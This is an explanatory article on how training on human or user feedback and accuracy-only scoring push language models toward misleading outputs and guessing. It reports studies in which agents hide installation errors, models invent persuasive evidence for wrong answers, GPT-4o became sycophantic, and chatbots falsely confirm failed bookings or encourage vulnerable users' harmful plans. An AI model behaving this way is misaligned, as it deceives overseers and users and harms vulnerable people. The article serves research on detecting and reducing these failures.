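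|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Honest logging would score higher only if the judge were more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. If the judge did not penalize the concealment itself, so that a hidden failure scored the same −4 as an open one, nothing short of certainty would be enough.

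The judge is wrong about the agent's policy. Once the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors, a silent log always means failure, and a judge who knew this would value the log correctly. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the judge knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic.

Suspicious judges cause a different problem. Suppose an agent is asked to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a Python library. Installing only Python earns 1 point, installing both earns 6, and trying but failing to install NumPy earns 0. Half of NumPy attempts succeed. The log normally records only errors, so a log with no errors could mean that NumPy installed smoothly or that the agent never tried. The agent can produce a longer log that confirms success, but it loses a point for this because the judge doesn't want to read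 it.

The best policy is to try NumPy with the normal log, which is worth 3 on average. If the judge thinks a silent log means success only 10% of the time, this policy looks worth 0.75 and the policy with the long log looks worth 2.5, so training picks the long log. If the judge instead thinks a silent log means success 90% of the time, the agent scores highest by skipping NumPy altogether, which looks worth 5.5 but is really worth 1.

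Lang and colleagues name two failures: deceptive inflation, where the judge overestimates the result, and overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that does not look best.

The proof starts from the gap between how good a policy looks to the judge and how good it is, which equals the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that training selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its gap must be larger. It must therefore make the judge overestimate more, underestimate less, or both, than the best policy does. The result also applies to DPO.

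The theorem doesn't establish how much value is lost, or how often the best-looking policy is the wrong one. It assumes a single judge with fixed values, and that the same events always produce the same record. Developers could in principle correct for the judge's blind spots if they knew what the judge believes on seeing each record. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of their two examples. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. No developer knows its annotators' beliefs in this detail, and in some cases even perfect knowledge of them would leave the judge's values ambiguous. For example, when CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so developers cannot tell from the labels how much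 the judge minds that setting.

### Judges with three minutes

A judge who has all the evidence but little time is in a similar position. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes models more convincing to such judges but no more accurate, using two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The team reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, where a program counts as correct if it passes all of a problem's unit tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

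The policies were 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The team first trained them to imitate good examples and then applied RL. They tried two reward models for reading, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for programming. A pilot study had found that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team gave a program full marks if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This score correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

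The judges were 35 experienced English readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after RL without knowing which model had produced each one.

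| Training score | Change in approval (points) | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' outputs were correct hardly more often after RL, but judges approved more of them. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RL. With the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

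Reduced effort by the judges doesn't explain the result. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RL (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the condition, made more errors after RL, so the result doesn't come from a few people who were easily misled.

The judges' written reasons suggest that RL made the reading model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. Before RL, those arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. In one case after RL, the model made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. One wrong program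 passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

The team also trained models with correctness as the score. These models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less than under the flawed scores. The larger rise under the flawed scores therefore came mainly from rewarding things other than correctness, not from RL itself.

### A reward model that never saw the story

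Wen and colleagues say that they used a standard RLHF pipeline and that the misleading outputs were an unintended result. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code, re-ran part of the reading experiment and concluded that the pipeline was far from standard.

They found that the reward model scored each argument without access to the story it was about. The model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

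The policy was not much better off, because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set lacked the information needed to answer the question. GPT-4o answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its judgments are probably a fair guide. A policy that cannot know the answer can increase its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code, each of their policies ended up giving the same answer, A or B, to almost every question.

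#### What changed when they fixed it

The original code did reproduce the pattern that worried them, in which the reward model's score rises during training while accuracy slips. They then changed the version with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which could not take in so much text, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered and the reward model could see which quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose to about 70%, from about 50% in the original, which is no better than guessing.

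To find out which change mattered, they ran an ablation, a test that undoes one change and keeps the others. With the new model and prompts but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories were necessary for most of the gain. But the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as the score rose, did not return.

This second result complicates the critics' case. In their summary they attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information, but the pattern disappeared while that information was still missing. The new model, the new prompts or both must have removed it, and the critics did not test the two changes separately. They reply that either explanation makes the original finding look fragile, which is reasonable, because the effect would then have depended on one ageing model or on details of the prompt.

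The ablation also does not show whether people would have been misled. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, and a policy whose accuracy stayed at chance could still learn to argue more persuasively. Only new human judgements could settle this, and the critics did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it too scored arguments without the story.

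They also did not redo the programming training, but they found milder problems in it. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are harder to read. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That result is now the stronger of the original paper's two, though it is based on ten students and a score that counted only two easy tests.

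#### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues answered that they deliberately withheld the article from the reward model to imitate real judges, who have too little time to check every claim against a long text. They added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also said that they never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They regard a flawed reward model as part of any realistic experiment.

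The argument is partly convincing, because annotators often judge answers without reading the sources. But even a hurried judge can check one quotation against the passage, as the judges in the human study could, so a policy that invents quotations risks being caught. The reward model could not make even this check, so it stood in for a judge with no access to the evidence.

The original experiment shows that a policy trained on a score that does not reflect the truth can become more convincing to people while being wrong just as often, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the reward model has access to the evidence. The re-analysis shows, for one reward model and one task, that training can teach a policy to be right when it has the information it needs. The control trained on correctness supports the same conclusion. How much a policy learns to mislead depends on how easily it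 can score well by looking right, and on whether it is able to be right instead.

#### Newer evidence on the same question

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports, from experiments unrelated to QuALITY, that evaluators were satisfied with answers that had become less trustworthy. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, a 48% increase from before training. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression).

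The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality, at about 10% for weasel words, 6% for empty rhetoric and 4% for each of the other two. These figures describe the models' language but don't show whether the answers left any reader with a false belief, which Wen and colleagues set out to measure.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case from a deployed chatbot involves user feedback. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

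The updated GPT‑4o flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

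OpenAI described this as an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. By OpenAI's account, the main reward signal had pushed against flattery, which suggests that not every reward signal encourages it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, called including thumbs-up data at all "risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

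The review before launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response over the testers' concerns. The user trial's measures included the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to please raters would naturally do well on that measure.

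OpenAI later said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, but a user who never discovers an error may stay satisfied.

### Why user feedback is easier to exploit

Unlike an annotator's choice between answers, a thumbs-up rates a single answer and comes from someone with a stake in the conversation. It costs the developer nothing, which makes it attractive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what might happen if developers trained on it directly. Carroll later worked with others on the re-analysis of the QuALITY experiment. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive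 to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strongly that incentive acts in ordinary RLHF.

The team used one language model to simulate users and rate the answers. They then trained another model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had already had safety training, to earn good ratings. Since the ratings did not come in pairs, they used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

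In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket or something similar with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users could not see the error, and they rated the chatbot poorly if it mentioned one. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking questions as if nothing had happened. Lang and colleagues' CUDA example involves the same kind of hidden failure, except that the person judging the model sees a log instead of a chat window.

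In another setting, users tempted by violence, theft or drugs asked a chatbot therapist for support, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Williams and colleagues varied how many users were "gameable" in this way. Even when only 2% were, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

#### Knowing who will rate the answer

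A policy can increase its average reward by targeting vulnerable users. Suppose the most vulnerable 2% of users give a thumbs-up (+1) for encouragement and a thumbs-down (−1) for sensible advice, while the other 98% do the reverse. Encouraging everyone gets an average reward of −0.96, and advising everyone sensibly gets +0.96. A policy that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers gets +1. This is only 0.04 more than advising everyone sensibly, but the entire gain comes from conversations with the most vulnerable users.

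If paid annotators with the same split of tastes rate the answers instead, and nothing in the prompt reveals which kind of annotator will do so, the policy can no longer target anyone. Its best option is to give everyone sensible advice. This is the main reason Williams and colleagues consider annotator labels harder to exploit. A policy can still learn tricks that work on most annotators, such as confident wording, but it can't adapt to an individual's weaknesses. The protection weakens when annotators write the prompts themselves, as in Anthropic's early data collection, because their messages then reveal something about them.

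Annotators also work from instructions, and a developer can train, screen and audit them. They may still miss events that the chat doesn't show. An annotator who read only the chat would have believed the false booking too.

#### Remedies that partly failed

The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

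Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. A developer who relied on these averages would have missed the harmful answers, because the model gave them only to a particular kind of user.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. They also described the gameable users in ways that suggested gullibility or dependence on the therapist, though they report that the result held without such explicit cues. They acknowledge that another setting, in which users felt good after following harmful advice and rated the chatbot accordingly, was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce when some users reward harm, but not how many real users do so or whether a company's other safeguards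 would catch the result. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

### Fewer unanswered questions, and errors people missed

Older evidence concerns whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes as models improve. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They gave the models five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, with 15 wordings of each kind of request. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning the model did not answer the question.

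Zhou and colleagues found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were correct more often. These models also avoided far fewer questions, but many of the answers they gave instead were plausible and wrong. Zhou and colleagues partly blamed developers who had tried to build models that were "never evasive". In a separate study, people who checked the models' outputs frequently overlooked errors, even on questions they knew to be hard. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty, however low, at which the models made no mistakes or people could reliably catch them. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, and someone who had seen it do the harder sum would have little reason to check the easy one.

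This result fits the concern that training teaches models to produce answers that look right, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences, because the models were trained with different mixtures of methods. The BLOOM versions had learned from many example tasks without any RLHF, while the LLaMA 2 chat models had been through RLHF. Avoidance also included text that happened not to answer the question, which models without this further training often produced because they were only continuing a document. Some of the early models' apparent caution was therefore an inability to follow instructions, and losing it did no harm.

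In a follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1, attempted tasks beyond their ability or failed at easy ones. The examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that the problem persisted in later models but not how common it was. The researchers did not test again whether people notice the errors.

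## How to score an answer of "I don't know"

Many of the models that Zhou and colleagues studied guessed rather than saying "I don't know". Whether a model guesses depends partly on how "I don't know" is scored in training and in the tests that developers use to compare models, most of which give it no points.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, which beats abstaining however small p is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday that the model doesn't know. If the model guesses September 10, it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses when it doesn't know gets a higher accuracy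 than one that abstains.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2026) give the most detailed analysis of this incentive in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They also give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

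Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks treat abstention. Nine give it essentially no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade answers to real users' requests on a 10-point scale, but abstaining can still score lower than making something up. Its graders are told to give 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

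Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data and methods and to decide which model to release. If a developer also uses a right-or-wrong check as the reward in RL, training directly encourages the model to guess. Preference labels may not fix this, because people tend to prefer confident wording.

### What a penalty for errors changes

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. For a model with probability p of being right,

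average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means p > (1 − p) × L. Solving for p gives the rule

answer only if p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

The number t is the correctness threshold. A model that is 60% sure of its answer should give it when L is 1 and withhold it when L is 3:

| Penalty for an error (L) | Correctness threshold (t) | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
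|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A developer can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With t at 0.75, the model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points by answering and 0.75 by abstaining, so it abstains. The two versions differ only in scale. Kalai and colleagues mainly used the second version in their experiments because its incentive is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

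C. K. Chow analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections as early as 1970, for recognition systems that can decline to classify an input, an ability later researchers call the reject option. Some school exams also deduct marks for wrong answers. On a test with five options per question, a penalty of a quarter of a point sets the threshold t at 20%, which is the chance of a blind guess being right, so guessing gains nothing on average.

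The rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer when L is 3, because 80% confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points. It will actually lose an average of 0.6 points. A penalty gives developers a reason to fix this overconfidence, but announcing the penalty doesn't help the model identify which of its answers are wrong.

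### Why models lack some answers

A model that had learned every fact would never need to answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, leaves gaps in its knowledge even if every sentence in the training data is true.

Their argument links producing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training data and the other half are random false ones. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set cutoff. The first theorem then puts a floor under the model's own errors:

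error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid responses and E is the number of possible errors. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of the statements above the cutoff under the model and their total probability in the real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

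For example, if someone's birthday isn't in the training data, nothing distinguishes the true date from the other 364, so the model can only guess on the test and misclassifies half the dates for that person. The theorem implies that its error rate when producing a date is about double that, so nearly every date it produces for that person is wrong.

How often a model faces a question it can't answer depends on how many facts its training data lacks. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this without listing the missing facts. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions will concern someone new. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals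 appear many times in its training data.

The "about" covers several corrections, the largest of which shrinks as the training data grows. For a 20% share and a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% with 100 million training examples but only about 8% with one million. This minimum can't be raised much, because the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a simple calibrated method with an error rate close to it. The method memorises every fact it has seen and picks at random for the rest.

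The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, with no pattern that would help a model work out one from the others. It also doesn't explain why models have often made up references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks store such details poorly.

More importantly, the floor applies to calibrated models, which state birthdays about as often as their training text does. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors but would be badly calibrated in this sense. Later training can therefore remove the errors by teaching the model to abstain. Whether developers want it to abstain depends partly on how they score abstention.

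### Stating the penalty in the question

Researchers have usually applied error penalties without telling the model about them. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, the instructions could be that a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Or they could be that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

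The second instruction reversed the ranking on SimpleQA. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It had scored lower before because it had withheld its guesses. Under the new instruction it attempted a further 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. Withholding them gives a better score if each error is penalized by even 0.11 points.

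#### The consistency check

The main experiment tested whether scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The team tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each pair of scores in the table shows the result without the check, then with it.

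| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 to 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 to 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.28 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.22 to 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

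The check lowered every model's accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores imply that it reduced accuracy by 10 points but also cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%. About a third of the answers it withheld would have been right. The check therefore improves Gemini 3 Pro's overall score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one, though a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

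Kalai and colleagues emphasise that with the rule stated, the check helped every model at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive, because the gain there came from a second attempt rather than from abstaining. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

The table also shows that even a hidden penalty makes the consistency check worthwhile, since every model scored higher with the check at L = 1 without being told the rule. Stating the rule makes the test fairer, because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it hasn't been told about. All four models scored higher at L = 1 once they were told. Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

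#### Too confident at higher stakes

The team also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at both penalties, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score means that the model was right on less than 75% of the questions it chose to answer at a penalty of 3, and less than 90% at a penalty of 9, even though the instructions had told it to answer only if its confidence was above that level.

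Accuracy can't reveal this failure, and the calibration scores that some benchmarks report are a poor substitute. These scores compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score, although a user would be better off without its answers.

### Whether models act on a stated penalty

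Open rubrics rely on a model being able to turn a number in its instructions into a decision. Kim and Jung (2026) tested a related skill in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions and told the models that they could abstain. The scoring rule gave 4 points for a correct answer and deducted 1 for a wrong one, so abstaining was always best with no correct option left.

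To rule out ignorance, Kim and Jung looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right option was included. When the right option was missing, GPT-5 still picked a wrong one on 10.2% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.4%. Changing the penalty made little difference. GPT-5-mini chose wrongly on 13.1% of the questions when the penalty for an error was half a point and 13.2% when it was 2 points. The wording of the instructions mattered much more. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose wrongly 31.2% of the time when it was given only the penalties, and 9.1% when it was also told to abstain if no option was valid.

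This is weaker evidence against open rubrics than it may appear. A correct answer was worth 4 points, so the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%, and the experiment did not test the caution that Kalai and colleagues required at 75% or 90%. Raising the penalty from half a point to 2 also should not have affected models that noticed the missing answer, since they should always abstain, or models that were sure of a wrong option, since they should always answer.

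Kim and Jung also describe *RiskEval* (2026), which varied the penalty for wrong answers more directly. Models often answered even when the penalty was high enough to make abstaining the better choice. Together with the negative scores on SimpleQA, this suggests that stating the scoring rule is a more reliable way to detect a lack of caution than to correct it.

### Questions that come without a penalty

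Users rarely say how serious an error would be for them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests have an advantage here, because their questions look more like what people type. Their experiment put the scoring rule in every prompt, so it can't show how a model that does well on open rubrics would behave when a user doesn't mention the stakes.

The right penalty also varies with the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. Kalai and colleagues cite a version of OpenAI's Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave) that ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits any positive L, so it is consistent with a threshold of 5% or 99%.

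If the penalty for wrong answers is too high, a model will withhold useful ones. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and a user asks a question for which a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one. If the model is 85% sure, it will abstain, although answering would have gained that user 0.7 points on average. OpenAI had this problem when it trained ChatGPT to be more cautious.

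A penalty may not be appropriate for some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and compares AI models, argues that models should never make up factual information, but that when they write code, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a reader may have no easy way to check a date. This is a reason to doubt that the programming benchmark SWE-bench needs a penalty, though Kalai and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

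Evaluators could instead omit the penalty from the question and score each answer by how serious an error would be. This would test whether a model can judge the stakes itself, which is closer to what a user needs. Evaluators would then have to set a penalty for every possible error, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is hard.

### Answers that are partly hedged

People who are unsure of an answer usually give it with a caveat, such as "I think it was 1912, but check". Scoring each response only as correct, wrong or an abstention leaves out the caveat. Kalai and colleagues, who use these three categories, call them deliberately simple.

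In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman divided hallucinations into two kinds, according to the news site The Decoder. In the first, the model continues a pattern by failing to express its uncertainty, accepting a false premise or carrying on with a mistake it has already made. In the second, it guesses wrong. Rewarding a model for answering "I don't know" gives it an alternative in both cases, but the user also loses any tentative answer that would have been useful.

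Scoring hedged answers separately would avoid this loss. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 if correct and −3 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.5 if correct and −0.5 if wrong, and an abstention earns 0. The best policy is then to abstain below 50% confidence, hedge between 50% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. A model that is 60% sure would hedge, with an expected score of 0.1, whereas under the simpler rule at L = 3 it would abstain.

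These numbers are only an illustration. A real version would need a grader that can recognise a hedge, and "probably" and "I am not certain, but" may express different levels of confidence. A model could also hedge every answer to lose fewer points when it is wrong. The scores above partly discourage this, because a model that is 95% sure expects 0.8 points from a plain answer and only 0.45 from a hedged one.

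### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis publishes a test that penalises wrong answers, AA-Omniscience, whose current version has 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Alongside accuracy, it reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model at the time.

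The rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong, out of those it either gets wrong or abstains on. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and abstains on 1. Its rate is 80%. Another answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 72. Its rate is 10%, although it made twice as many errors. The rate is meant to describe what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but it leaves out lucky guesses because they count as correct.

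Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1. Combining this score with the hallucination rate gives a rough idea of how often two of the leading models answer correctly, answer wrongly or say "I don't know", and how they would compare under a higher penalty for wrong answers.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
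|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65% | 59% |
| Wrong | 17% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly answered | 17% | 37% |
| Net score (L = 1) | 48 | 54 |
| Score if L were 3 | 13 | 45 |

Claude Opus 5.5 knows more of the answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on how serious an error is, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. On the first version of the test, in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder version that leaves out questions most models had mastered, so its higher score reflects real progress.

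A model can make fewer wrong guesses without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, which also got slightly more questions right. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but this isn't strictly comparable with the 51% because Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions in between.

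Figures from different tests are even harder to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2% and later the same day as 2%. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model can't be measures of the same thing, and a reader needs to know the questions and the denominator before drawing conclusions from either.

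Kalai and colleagues doubt that a separate hallucination test can change much while the main scoreboards reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this concern by including AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gets a tenth of the rest wrong, one more guess improves its expected score only if the guess is more than about 59% likely to be right. If the model answers 80% correctly, the threshold rises to about 77%, because each wrong guess is then a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

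## Training models to abstain when they are unsure

When developers use a test score as a reward in RL, rather than only to rank finished models, the score changes which answers a model attempts. If the model stops attempting answers, it has no attempts left to learn from.

### Rewarding three outcomes

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With this error penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

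They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method in which the model answers each question several times and learns from how the answers compare:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

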